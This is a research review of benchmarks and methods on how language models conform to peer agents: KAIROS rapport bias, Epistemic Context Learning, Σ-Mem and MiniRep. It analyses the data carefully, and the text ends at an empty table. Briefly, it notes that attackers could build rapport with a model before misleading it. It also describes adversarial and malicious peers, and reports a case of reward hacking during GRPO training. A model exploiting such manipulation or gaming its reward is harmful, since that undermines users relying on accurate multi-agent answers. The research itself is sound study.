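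GPT-4o mostly kept its answers where it had good grounds for them and followed its peers where it was guessing. On a scheduling task, it scored 99.7% alone and 91.7% under Trust. On the swapping task, it scored 34.6% alone, close to chance with three options, and 1.4% under Trust. Much of that second drop can't be due to the peers' record, because GPT-4o also fell to 14.1% on the swapping task under Wrong Guidance, where the peers had no record.

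Whenever BenchForm's unanimous peers have a record, it wrongly predicts whether their final answer is right. The most useful extra condition would keep the peers' final answer wrong but give them a bad record. Only a model that weighs records would follow these peers much less often than it does under Trust. Adding peers who are right both early and late would complete the design.

Other comparisons can isolate social pressure. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models conformed more when ballots carried names than when they were anonymous. A name on a ballot is not evidence about which option is better, so inference can't easily explain the difference. Some of the effect might not require peers, since *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) points out that conformity tests had not controlled for the mere repetition of an answer.

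None of these conditions separates the effect of reliability from that of rapport. To do that, the history would have to mark the correct answers and include rounds in which the peers were right and the subject model was wrong. A model that judges peers by reliability would then follow them in the final round despite their earlier disagreements. A model that judges them by rapport, or merely continues the pattern of disagreement, would reject their answer.

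## What does KAIROS vary, and what did it find?

In each trial, KAIROS scripts peers who agree or disagree with the answer the model gave alone. It also varies how often the same peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds. The main finding is that a record of agreement makes models more willing to follow peers who now disagree with them, even when those peers are wrong.

In the 2025 version of the benchmark, Song and colleagues called the record of agreement "trust" and tested five models from 2024 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the later version, described in *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2026) use the more accurate word "rapport" and include larger models.

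### Building a trial

In the 2025 version, the subject model starts by answering a question several times with no peers present. Its most frequent answer counts as its original answer. To estimate its confidence, the experimenters run it repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and average the probabilities it gives to the options. They then calculate the entropy of these averages, where p_k is the probability of option k:

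H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one option and highest when every option is equally likely. A question counts as low-confidence if its entropy is above the median for the dataset and high-confidence if it is below, so half the questions are high-confidence however unsure the model is. Entropy also depends on the number of options, so a pure guess between two options can count as more confident than a clear preference among four. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 70% on one option and 10% on each of three others has an entropy of 0.94.

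Next, the experimenters write a history of four earlier rounds with three to six peers. Each round shows a question, the subject model's own answer and the peers' answers, but not the correct answer. The peers agree with the model in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the rounds. Song and colleagues describe this level of agreement as a property of each individual peer, but their published algorithm applies one level to all the peers in a trial, so the model never has to choose between a peer who usually agreed with it and one who usually did not.

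In the final round, the peers take one of three actions. The planet question from the invented trial, where the correct answer is Jupiter, illustrates each one.

| Peers' action | If the model first answered Jupiter (right) | If the model first answered Saturn (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Jupiter | Saturn |
| Oppose-hard | The most plausible wrong answer, perhaps Saturn | Another plausible wrong answer, perhaps Neptune |
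| Oppose-easy | The least plausible wrong answer, perhaps Earth | The correct answer, Jupiter |

"Oppose-easy" peers give the correct answer when the model was wrong, so "easy" seems to refer to how easily the model can end up with the right answer. It needs only to accept the peers' answer if it was wrong, or reject an implausible alternative if it was right. Oppose-hard peers don't help a model that was wrong, because they give it a different wrong answer.

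This scheme doesn't work for two-option questions. If the model was wrong, the only other option is correct, so oppose-hard peers have no second wrong answer to give. Two of the nine datasets, MacGyver and CommonsenseQA 2.0, contain only two-option questions, and the 2025 version does not explain how it handles them.

The algorithm draws an action separately for each peer, but Song and colleagues report their results by a single action per trial, which suggests that the peers in a trial usually took the same action. The final prompt contains the history, the new question and the peers' answers to it, but not the model's original answer. The abstract mentions expert and novice roles, but the prompt doesn't label any peer as either, so a peer can seem like an expert only through its record.

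### The 3,000 questions

BenchForm drew all its questions from one collection of reasoning problems. KAIROS covers a wider range of tasks.

| Category | Dataset | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | 334 | Logic and other reasoning problems |
| Reasoning | LiveCodeBench | 333 | Predicting what a program will output |
| Reasoning | MATH-500 | 333 | Mathematics problems from the two hardest levels |
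| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 335 | Questions across many academic subjects |
| Knowledge | TruthfulQA | 333 | Questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Common sense | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 333 | Everyday facts |
| Common sense | Social IQa | 333 | People's motives and reactions |
| Creativity | BrainTeaser | 333 | Lateral thinking puzzles |
| Creativity | MacGyver | 333 | Whether a practical problem can be solved |

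LiveCodeBench and MATH-500 had no wrong answer options, so Song and colleagues used Llama 3.1-8B to write them and then checked the results. Llama 3.1-8B is also one of the five models they tested, and it may be especially likely to choose wrong answers that it wrote itself.

### What the scores reward

KAIROS reports accuracy alone, accuracy with peers, resistance (*R*) and utility (*U*). If *p* is the share of questions that a model gets right alone, these measures are linked by a simple formula:

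accuracy with peers = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *U*

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time alone, and with peers it keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 25% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy with peers is then 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 58%.

Song and colleagues measure robustness as the relative change in accuracy: the accuracy with peers minus the accuracy alone, divided by the accuracy alone. In the example, it is −2/60, or −3.3%. In some tables, they use the same name for the difference in percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 40.2% to 43.8% on MATH-500, which they list as a change of 3.6%, though the relative change is about 9%.

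The three actions are meant to be equally common, which limits how much peers can help. Only supporting peers are right when the model was right, and only oppose-easy peers are right when it was wrong, so peers are right in about a third of trials either way (two-option questions aside). A model that always copied them would have 33% resistance, 33% utility and 33% accuracy. A utility of 25% is quite high, because no peer gives the correct answer in two-thirds of the trials where the model was wrong.

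This mix of trials is likely to lower most models' accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on its own and adopts 30% of opposing answers, whether they are right or wrong. It loses 12 points of accuracy through harmful revisions (0.60 × 2/3 × 0.30) and gains 4 through beneficial ones (0.40 × 1/3 × 0.30). To break even, it would have to accept correct challenges at three times the rate of wrong ones.

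More accurate models also have more correct answers to lose. A model that is right 40% of the time alone and is just as easily swayed falls only to 38%, a relative change of −5%, compared with −13% for the 60% model. KAIROS therefore rates the less accurate model as more robust, even though both respond to their peers in the same way.

### What happened to accuracy?

Four of the five models in the 2025 version became less accurate when they saw peers' answers. The figures in this table combine the models' results on the nine datasets.

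| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9% | 48.8% | +1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5% | 52.3% | −10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.0% | 58.4% | −8.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 47.9% | 43.8% | −8.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 56.5% | 52.5% | −7.0% |

Qwen2.5-3B's improvement came entirely from MacGyver, where it scored 34% alone and 44% with peers. These questions have two options, so 34% is well below chance, and changing an answer was more likely to correct it than to make it wrong. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74% to 49% on the same questions.

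Without any intervention, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on reasoning questions fell only from 40.0% to 38.2%, but Song and colleagues' summary table lists a 27.7% drop. That row is mislabeled, since it matches the model's results with a special prompt. The error also affects the averages for untrained models that they calculate from the table.

### The effect of past agreement

The rapport result is clearest when the peers' current action stays the same and only the history changes. Song and colleagues give these figures for Qwen2.5-14B in the 2025 version:

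| Peers in the final round | Measure | No past agreement | Full past agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Resistance | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Oppose-hard | Resistance | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Oppose-easy | Resistance | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Support | Utility | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Oppose-easy | Utility | 67.1% | 72.5% |

When peers opposed a right answer with a plausible wrong one, the model made harmful revisions 32.5% of the time if they had never agreed with it before and 46.0% if they always had. Past agreement had a larger effect when the wrong answer was implausible.

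A record of agreement also made the model slightly more willing to accept correct answers. With no past agreement, it was 2.5 times as likely to accept a correct challenge to a wrong answer as an implausible challenge to a right one. With full past agreement, the ratio fell to 1.5. Rapport thus seems to have made the model both more open to advice and less selective about it.

If the 15 combinations of five levels and three actions are equally common, each resistance figure for this model is based on only about 128 answers and each utility figure on about 72. The fall from 67.5% to 54.0% then has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and the rise in utility could easily be chance. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because Song and colleagues report the same pattern across model sizes, families and training methods.

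In the support trials, utility includes corrections that the model can't have got from its peers. With no past agreement, the model corrected 9.2% of its wrong answers even though its peers repeated them. Some of these corrections may be random. An example command in the code repository, declare-lab's *KAIROS*, runs the evaluation at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to the model's choice of words. KAIROS has no condition in which the model answers again without peers, so such changes can't be subtracted from the results.

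Peers' current answers mattered more than their history. Averaged over the models, resistance was 31.7 points higher with supporting peers than with oppose-hard peers. Past agreement changed which final answers the models gave but had little effect on their confidence in them. Song and colleagues take this to mean that trust mainly affects what a model chooses, not how certain it is.

### Are larger models more robust?

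The two versions give different impressions of the effect of model size. Larger models had higher resistance to misleading peers. Among the Qwen models, it rose from 67% at 3 billion parameters to 74% at 14 billion. But in 2025, Song and colleagues described larger models as more sensitive to such peers. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3% for models with 3 billion parameters and 12.2% for the one with 14 billion. These averages include models both before and after training, which often made them easier to sway. The larger models were also more accurate alone, so they had more right answers to lose.

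In 2026, Song and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes and concluded that larger models are more resilient. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.65% for models with up to 32 billion parameters and by 3.64% for larger ones. The difference is modest and may partly reflect which models were in each group.

The gap became much wider when the prompt told models to be confident and independent. The smaller models' loss grew to 11.25%, while the larger models' loss disappeared, leaving a change of +0.12%. A model that ignored its peers completely would score zero on this measure, so we would need separate results for resistance and utility to tell whether the prompt helped the larger models judge peers' answers or just made them ignore those answers more often. Hussain and Nielbo later tested a similar persona from BenchForm and found that it raised resistance but lowered utility, which is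 a reason for caution about the larger models' result.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Song and colleagues tried prompts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to improve the five models in the 2025 version. These are the average results, with each dataset weighted equally.

| Method | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with peers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 51.2% | −6.9% |
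| Empowered prompt | 59.9% | 52.4% | −12.5% |
| Reflection | 55.0% | 48.2% | −12.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 44.2% | −16.8% |
| GRPO without peers | 67.0% | 56.7% | −15.4% |
| GRPO with peers | 65.6% | 60.7% | −7.5% |

With the empowered prompt, which encourages the model to be confident and to evaluate its peers critically, accuracy rose slightly when peers were present but rose more when the models were alone. Robustness therefore fell, because the gap between the two scores grew.

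Qwen2.5-3B's results on MATH-500 are an extreme example. The empowered prompt raised its accuracy alone from 32% to 63%, but its accuracy with peers barely changed, from 37% to 34%. Since telling a model to be confident can't teach it mathematics, the prompt probably led it to work through problems that it had previously answered straight away. When it saw other answers, it probably stopped doing so or stopped trusting the result. By the robustness measure, the model became far more vulnerable to its peers, even though it gave almost as many right answers with them as before.

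Reflection, which Weng and colleagues had also tried, lowered accuracy with peers on average. This accuracy rose from 52.3% to 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell for both Llama models, dropping from 52.5% to 40.6% for Llama 3.1-8B.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. Here, the examples showed the history and the peers' answers, followed by the correct answer in a fixed template. The result was worse than with no fine-tuning, since resistance fell by about 16 points while utility rose by less than 7.

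The models may have learned to copy their peers. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2-3B accepted 94.5% of correct challenges to its wrong answers, up from 44.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B kept 100% of its right answers when peers supported them, up from 81.0%. A model that always copied its peers would do well in both situations, because the peers are right in both. It would do badly when peers gave plausible wrong answers, and in that situation the fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than the original models.

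### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) works by comparing a model's answers with one another. For each training question, the model produces a group of answers, eight in this case. Each answer gets a reward, and the method calculates its advantage over the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

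If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce the others, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

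The training set contained 10,000 items from different datasets than the test set. Song and colleagues trained some models on the questions alone and others on KAIROS-style prompts that included a history and peers' answers. In the simplest setup, the models could reason freely before answering, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

Both kinds of training made the models much more accurate alone, but models trained with peers kept more of this gain when peers were present. They scored 4.0 points higher in that setting than models trained without peers, though 1.4 points lower alone. A model trained without peers gets better at answering questions but gets no practice dealing with misleading answers, which may explain why the gap between its accuracy alone and its accuracy with peers grew.

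Even GRPO with peers did not improve robustness on average. The relative change was −7.5%, compared with −6.9% for untrained models. This is partly because the reward is for right answers and doesn't compare the model's answers with peers to its answers alone. But accuracy with peers rose from 51.2% to 60.7%, which should matter more to a user who needs right answers from a group of agents. The robustness measure doesn't reflect that gain because accuracy without peers rose too.

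Some of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering, which the untrained models' prompt did not allow. Song and colleagues do not test untrained models with the prompt used for GRPO, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from the effect of training. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65% alone after GRPO with peers, barely more than the 63% it scored with the empowered prompt. When peers were present, it scored 60% after GRPO, compared with 34% with the empowered prompt. In this case, GRPO mainly preserved the model's performance when peers were present.

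Training helped much less in the most difficult situation, when oppose-hard peers challenged the model's right answers. Qwen2.5-14B's resistance rose only from 54.0% to 57.7%, so the trained model still gave up more than four in ten of these answers.

More elaborate training did not help. One variant asked models to reason as a debate between several inner voices, and another also rewarded them for doing so. Models trained with the simple setup had the highest average accuracy, both alone and with peers.

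Song and colleagues also tried training a model only on questions it had found difficult. This reduced robustness, especially when they kept only the questions the model had first answered wrongly. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, Qwen2.5-14B trained on all questions scored 81% alone and 78% with peers. When trained only on the questions it had got wrong, it scored 83% alone and 48% with peers.

They suggest that filtering removes variety that models need. There may be a more specific reason. If a model trains only on questions it originally answered wrong, peers who support its answer are always wrong too, and any peer who is right disagrees with it. The model never sees a case in which it should keep its original answer, so it can learn to drop that answer whenever peers are around.

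### Past agreement is not reliability

*Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* describes its peers as having "varying reliability", but two peers can have the same rapport level even if one is always right and the other always wrong.

Suppose a subject model got two of the four earlier questions right. Peer D agreed with both right answers and corrected both mistakes, so it was right all four times. Peer E repeated both mistakes and disagreed with both right answers, so it was never right. KAIROS puts both peers at the same level, 50%, because each agreed with the model half the time. At the 100% level, a peer has exactly the same record as the subject model, including every mistake.

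Agreement with a peer still gives some information about the peer's reliability, as long as the subject model is right often enough. How much depends on the model's accuracy and the number of options. As calculated earlier, a model that is right on 60% of two-option questions agrees with an independent peer of 90% accuracy 58% of the time. With an independent peer of 60% accuracy, it agrees 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Four rounds are far too few to detect a difference of six percentage points.

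To see how little the model learns, suppose its prior is that a peer is equally likely to be right 90% or 60% of the time. Before any rounds, its estimate of the peer's reliability is 0.75. The table shows how four rounds should change this estimate. For questions with four options, the calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the three wrong ones.

| Subject model | Agreement with a 90% peer | Agreement with a 60% peer | Estimate after no agreement in four rounds | Estimate after full agreement |
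|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, two options | 58% | 52% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Right 60% of the time, four options | 55% | 41% | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Right 90% of the time, two options | 82% | 58% | 0.61 | 0.84 |

A model can therefore reasonably be somewhat more willing to follow peers who have agreed with it, particularly if it is usually right. A model that is right half the time on two-option questions should ignore agreement, because it will agree with every independent peer half the time, however accurate that peer is. If peers tend to make the same mistakes as the subject model, agreement is even weaker evidence of their reliability than the table suggests.

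The change in Qwen2.5-14B's behavior is therefore not necessarily a bias. To judge whether the change was too large, we would need to know how confident the model was on each question and what it assumed about its peers. KAIROS measures confidence, but it has no standard for how much rapport should affect the model's answers at a given level of confidence.

In KAIROS, the peers' history should have no influence on a model's final answer. The algorithm chooses the peers' final action without regard to that history, so peers who always agreed with the model are right in the final round no more often than peers who never did. In BenchForm, by contrast, the histories are misleading. A model can't infer from a single KAIROS prompt that the history is irrelevant. Treating past agreement as weak evidence of reliability would often be sensible elsewhere, but in KAIROS it only lowers accuracy.

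The rapport results are best read as a measure of how strongly past agreement influences a model. This matters because an attacker could gain influence simply by agreeing with a model for a few rounds before misleading it. A model could resist this tactic by ignoring its peers' histories entirely, but it would then be no better at telling Peer D from Peer E.

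## Do models use a peer's track record?

Models can often tell which peer has been reliable, but they don't always use that information. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested this with histories in which one peer had always been right and the others always wrong. Small models that received the history and the current answers in a single prompt relied mostly on the current answers. Models that had to assess their peers first used the record much more, and some then repeated a previously reliable peer's mistakes, which they wouldn't have made alone.

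### Two peers and five earlier rounds

The first experiment has two peers and five rounds before the current one. One peer is right in all six rounds, and the other is always wrong. In one version, the peers give only their final answers to the current question, and in the other they also show their reasoning.

The history lists the earlier questions and both peers' answers but not the correct answers, so the subject model has to judge who was right. It can do this by working through the earlier questions. Before training, Qwen 2.5-3B solved 51% of the Math500 problems on its own. At that rate, it would solve at least one of five earlier problems 97% of the time, and only the reliable peer's answer would match its own.

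Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train separate copies of two small models for each version, and further copies without any peers. They then changed the final round in two ways. In Flip, the peers swap roles, so the one with the perfect record is wrong and the other is right. In All-Wrong, both are wrong.

| Model and dataset | Peers show | Trained and tested alone | Standard | Flip | All-Wrong |
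|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, Math500 | Answers | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, Math500 | Answers and reasoning | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Math500 | Answers | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Math500 | Answers and reasoning | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, LiveCode | Answers | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, LiveCode | Answers and reasoning | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
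| Llama 3.2-3B, LiveCode | Answers | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, LiveCode | Answers and reasoning | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

A model that relied on the record should do much worse under Flip, because it would follow the peer that is now wrong. Most scores changed little. Two of the eight fell by more than ten points or rose by more than eight, but only when peers showed no reasoning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models learned very little from the history about whom to trust.

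### What does a small drop under Flip mean?

A model would show a small drop whether it ignored its peers' track records, checked their reasoning, or solved the problem itself.

With answers only, Qwen almost always chose one of its two peers' answers instead of solving the problem itself. Its Flip score on Math500 was 62.2%, close to the 64.9% that the copy trained without peers scored alone, but its score fell to 5.4% in All-Wrong, where both peers were wrong. If it had been solving 62% of the problems itself, it would still have solved them in All-Wrong.

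The 10.8-point drop suggests that the model relied on the record for roughly 11% of its answers, because Flip turns those answers from right to wrong and leaves the rest unchanged. On the other 89%, the model chose the right peer about 70% of the time, presumably by judging which answer looked more plausible. The 11% estimate is uncertain because the Math500 percentages are consistent with a test set of just 37 problems, in which case the drop would be only four problems.

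The standard condition provides clearer evidence that Qwen underused the record. The reliable peer is always correct in this condition, so a model that identified and copied that peer would score 100%, but Qwen scored 73.0%.

When peers showed their reasoning, their track record made almost no difference. Three of the four Flip scores with reasoning were within three points of the standard score, and all four were far above what the models scored alone. The record's small effect isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that can follow a worked solution to a mathematics problem has better evidence than five earlier rounds.

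Zhou and colleagues describe the collapse on All-Wrong as severe conformity, and the models did give up many answers that they could probably have found alone. However, exactly one of the two peers was right in every training example, so the models learned that one of the peers' answers was always correct. All-Wrong is the first time they see every peer be wrong. A model trained with some rounds like this might do much better.

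### Recognizing a reliable peer and following it

Zhou and colleagues also asked models directly which peer was the most trustworthy, showing them only the history. These tests had four peers, one always right and three always wrong, and used harder questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Named the reliable peer, MMLU-Pro | Named the reliable peer, GPQA |
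|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 92.5% |

Guessing would identify the right peer 25% of the time. The two Qwen models were trained with rewards for naming the right peer, but they still did poorly on GPQA. This is partly because they couldn't answer many of the earlier questions, but that doesn't seem to explain it fully. On its own, Qwen 3-8B answers roughly half of GPQA questions correctly. If it answered the earlier questions equally well and named the peer it agreed with most often, it would identify the right peer about 60 to 70% of the time (assuming that the three unreliable peers always chose different wrong options).

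Models sometimes named the reliable peer but didn't follow it. With answers only, Qwen 3-4B named the right peer on 21 of the 40 GPQA test questions but answered seven of those 21 wrongly, even though copying the peer it had just named would have given it the correct answer every time. DeepSeek V3.2 made the same mistake on five of 34 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash made it on none of 37.

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5-mini named the right peer 98.9% of the time but answered only 87.8% of questions correctly. On at least 11% of questions, it therefore overruled the peer it considered most trustworthy and was wrong. The peer's record makes this hard to justify unless GPT-5-mini was extremely confident in its own answer. Many MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. If a peer has answered five out of five questions correctly, its answer to a ten-option question favors that option over each alternative by a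 factor of 54, assuming a uniform prior and evenly spread mistakes.

To name a peer, a model has to compare past answers, as the prompt explicitly tells it to. Using the record in a single prompt requires the model to make that comparison without being told to, while also considering a new question and several plausible answers. It must then give the result more weight than its own impression of those answers.

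A model's choice of which peer to name influenced its answers. On GPQA with answers only, Qwen 3-8B was right 75% of the time when it had named the reliable peer and 33% of the time when it hadn't. Zhou and colleagues drew the earlier questions at random, so harder current questions in the second group are unlikely to explain the difference. The groups had only 16 and 24 questions, so the size of the difference is still uncertain.

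### Assess the peers first, then answer

One remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profile, the current question and the peers' answers, but not the history. The model therefore can't base a peer's profile on how plausible that peer's current answer looks.

Even without training, this raised accuracy on LiveCode with answers only from 50.0% to 75.7% for Qwen 2.5-3B and from 37.8% to 63.5% for Llama 3.2-3B. The models had the same information as before, so the improvement came from the order in which they considered it.

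Zhou and colleagues then compared two ways to train the models. In the implicit version, the profile can take any form, and the only reward is for a correct final answer. In the explicit version, the first stage ends with the name of the most trustworthy peer. That stage earns a reward of 1 for the right name and 0 otherwise, while the second stage earns its reward for the final answer. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B:

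| Dataset | Peers show | Single prompt | Two stages, implicit | Two stages, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | Answers | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Math500 | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| LiveCode | Answers | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| LiveCode | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

The reward for naming the right peer backfired when the model saw everything in a single prompt. In the answers-only setting, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 62.2% on Math500 and from 75.7% to 55.4% on LiveCode. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what it is meant to encourage. In training, the peer with the good record was also right in the current round, so a model could try to identify that peer from the current answers and ignore the history.

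Zhou and colleagues tested the method on larger models with four peers in two settings. In the natural setting, the peers are real models of very different ability, with Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one. Gains in this setting were uneven. With answers only, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.8% on MMLU-Pro when working alone and 85.6% with the explicit method. They suspect that a peer so similar to Gemini 3 Pro could add little.

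In the adversarial setting, one model, Qwen3-30B, writes every peer's arguments. It defends the correct answer for one peer and a wrong answer for each of the other three, always confidently, so writing style doesn't reveal who is right. These are the MMLU-Pro results with answers only:

| Model | Alone | Peers' answers, no history | Explicit profile | Explicit profile, Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
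| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Without a history, the peers' answers barely helped, since three of the four were wrong. With a profile, every model improved. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the two stages, because the baseline models had no history. Results were more mixed on GPQA, where Gemini 3 Pro reached 100% but GPT-5-mini fell from 87.5% without a history to 85.0% with an explicit profile, a difference of one question.

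A longer history made little difference. When peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 3-4B scored 87.8% on MMLU-Pro with two earlier rounds, 90.0% with five and 88.9% with eight. Because each peer was either always right or always wrong, two rounds were usually enough to identify the reliable one.

### When a good record becomes misleading

The Flip results in the last column show that the models now used the record. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by 31 points when the peers swapped roles, and by 50 points, from 96.7% to 46.7%, with an implicit profile. It answers 85.6% of these questions correctly alone, so it was giving up many correct answers it could have found itself.

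Whether this is too much trust depends on how often peers swap roles. Compared with answering alone, the explicit profile raised Gemini's score by 12.2 points in the standard condition and lowered it by 18.9 under Flip, so the profile would help overall if peers swapped roles in fewer than about 39% of rounds. For the implicit profile, the limit is 22%. GPT-5-mini gained less, 7.8 points, but lost only 1.1 under Flip, so it would benefit overall even if peers swapped roles in most rounds.

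The profile also made models easier to mislead when every peer was wrong. On GPQA with answers only, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% alone. When all four peers were wrong, it scored 72.5% without a history and 35.0% with an explicit profile. Zhou and colleagues partly fixed this by having the model work out its own answer separately and adding that answer to the second stage. With all peers wrong, Gemini's score then rose from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek's from 45.0% to 65.0%, with no loss of accuracy in the standard condition.

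### Σ-Mem: a record for each kind of question

A developer can also keep the record outside the model. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) describes a memory that tracks how well each peer does on different kinds of questions. A central model, which corresponds to the subject model here, chooses which peer's answer to accept. After each choice, the memory receives the correct verdict on every peer's answer, which is much better feedback than Zhou and colleagues' histories provide.

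The memory represents each question as a list of numbers, so that it can measure how similar two questions are. It stores each peer's results in a matrix. For a new question, the peer's score works out to a sum over past questions:

score = η × Σ γ^a × c × s²

Here *c* is +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong, *s* is the similarity between the past question and the new one, and *a* is the number of updates since. The factor γ is less than 1, so older results count less, and η sets the scale. Suppose γ is 0.9, η is 1, and a peer has been right on two mathematics questions and then wrong on a third. The score for a new question of exactly the same kind (*s* = 1) is 0.81 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.71. For an unrelated question (*s* = 0), the score is zero.

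Separate records for each type of question matter for these peers. On the training questions, Gemma-3-4B solved 81% of arithmetic word problems but answered only 13% of reading questions correctly, while Phi-4-mini answered 84% of the reading questions correctly. A γ close to 1 reduces the effect of luck, but the memory then takes longer to reflect a change in a peer.

A second matrix records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, to help the system recognize when agreement isn't independent evidence. But each update subtracts the group's average result from each peer's result, so a question that all the peers get wrong adds nothing to the matrix, even though that is when their agreement is most misleading. With three peers, the update is also the same whether two are right and one is wrong or the reverse. Adding this matrix usually improved accuracy, but only by a few points.

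Feng and colleagues tested the memory by taking questions that the strongest peer had answered correctly and another peer had answered wrongly, then swapping the two peers' answers on some of them. When they swapped the answers on 90% of these questions, the peer that had been strongest was usually wrong on them.

| Method | No swaps | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's own judgement | 66.9% | 67.7% | 66.3% | 66.1% |
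| Qwen3-8B with Σ-Mem | 67.7% | 63.8% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Memory scores alone, Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 57.9% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B's own judgement | 66.5% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | 71.8% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 77.0% |
| One overall record per peer | 51.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| Always choose Qwen2.5-Coder | 48.4% | 62.9% | 69.7% | 75.8% |

In the "with Σ-Mem" rows, the memory changes the central model's internal activations while the model judges each answer. In the "memory scores alone" row, the system picks the peer with the highest score without looking at any answers. At the 90% swap rate, using the scores alone was 6.5 points better for Qwen3-8B than combining the same record with the model's judgement, so having a good record did not ensure that the model used it well. Qwen3.5-9B did better when it combined the record with its own judgement, except when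 there were no swaps.

The "one overall record" row uses the beta distribution and gives older results less weight. It did badly without swaps because it did not separate a peer's skill in mathematics from its skill in reading. At 90%, when one peer was best at nearly everything, this simple count beat Σ-Mem for three of the five central models.

With half the answers swapped, the memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five central models by 2 to 4 points. Feng and colleagues argue that it accurately recorded an ambiguous history. But always choosing Qwen2.5-Coder would have scored 62.9%, so the record still contained useful information about the peers. A memory that reflected this ambiguity should also have left the decision to the central model, which was more accurate without it.

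Feng and colleagues also tested the memory on 17,403 questions from other kinds of tasks. A simple majority vote was 59.1% accurate, and weighting each peer's vote by that peer's memory score raised accuracy to about 61%. With Qwen3-0.6B as the central model, nearly all of this gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, where Gemma was more than twice as accurate as either of the other peers.

### MiniRep: reputation without correct answers

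Systems often have no way to learn which agents were right. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reputation system for this case. The system combines the answers of ten agents, up to three of which may be malicious. It estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with the others and from a small language model's verdict on it. It uses these estimates to update a long-term and a recent quality record for each agent, and keeps a third record of suspicious behavior.

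MiniRep bases an agent's influence on its past reputation, then reduces that influence if the agent's current answer looks poor or suspicious. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, and then takes a weighted vote among seven of the ten agents. Quality depends partly on agreement with other agents, so MiniRep's records partly measure rapport with the group, and an agent that is right when most others are wrong may lose reputation.

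Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including majority voting and several older reputation systems. They used 100 tasks from each of three datasets. Every method received the same answers, which the agents had not discussed with each other.

| Dataset and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
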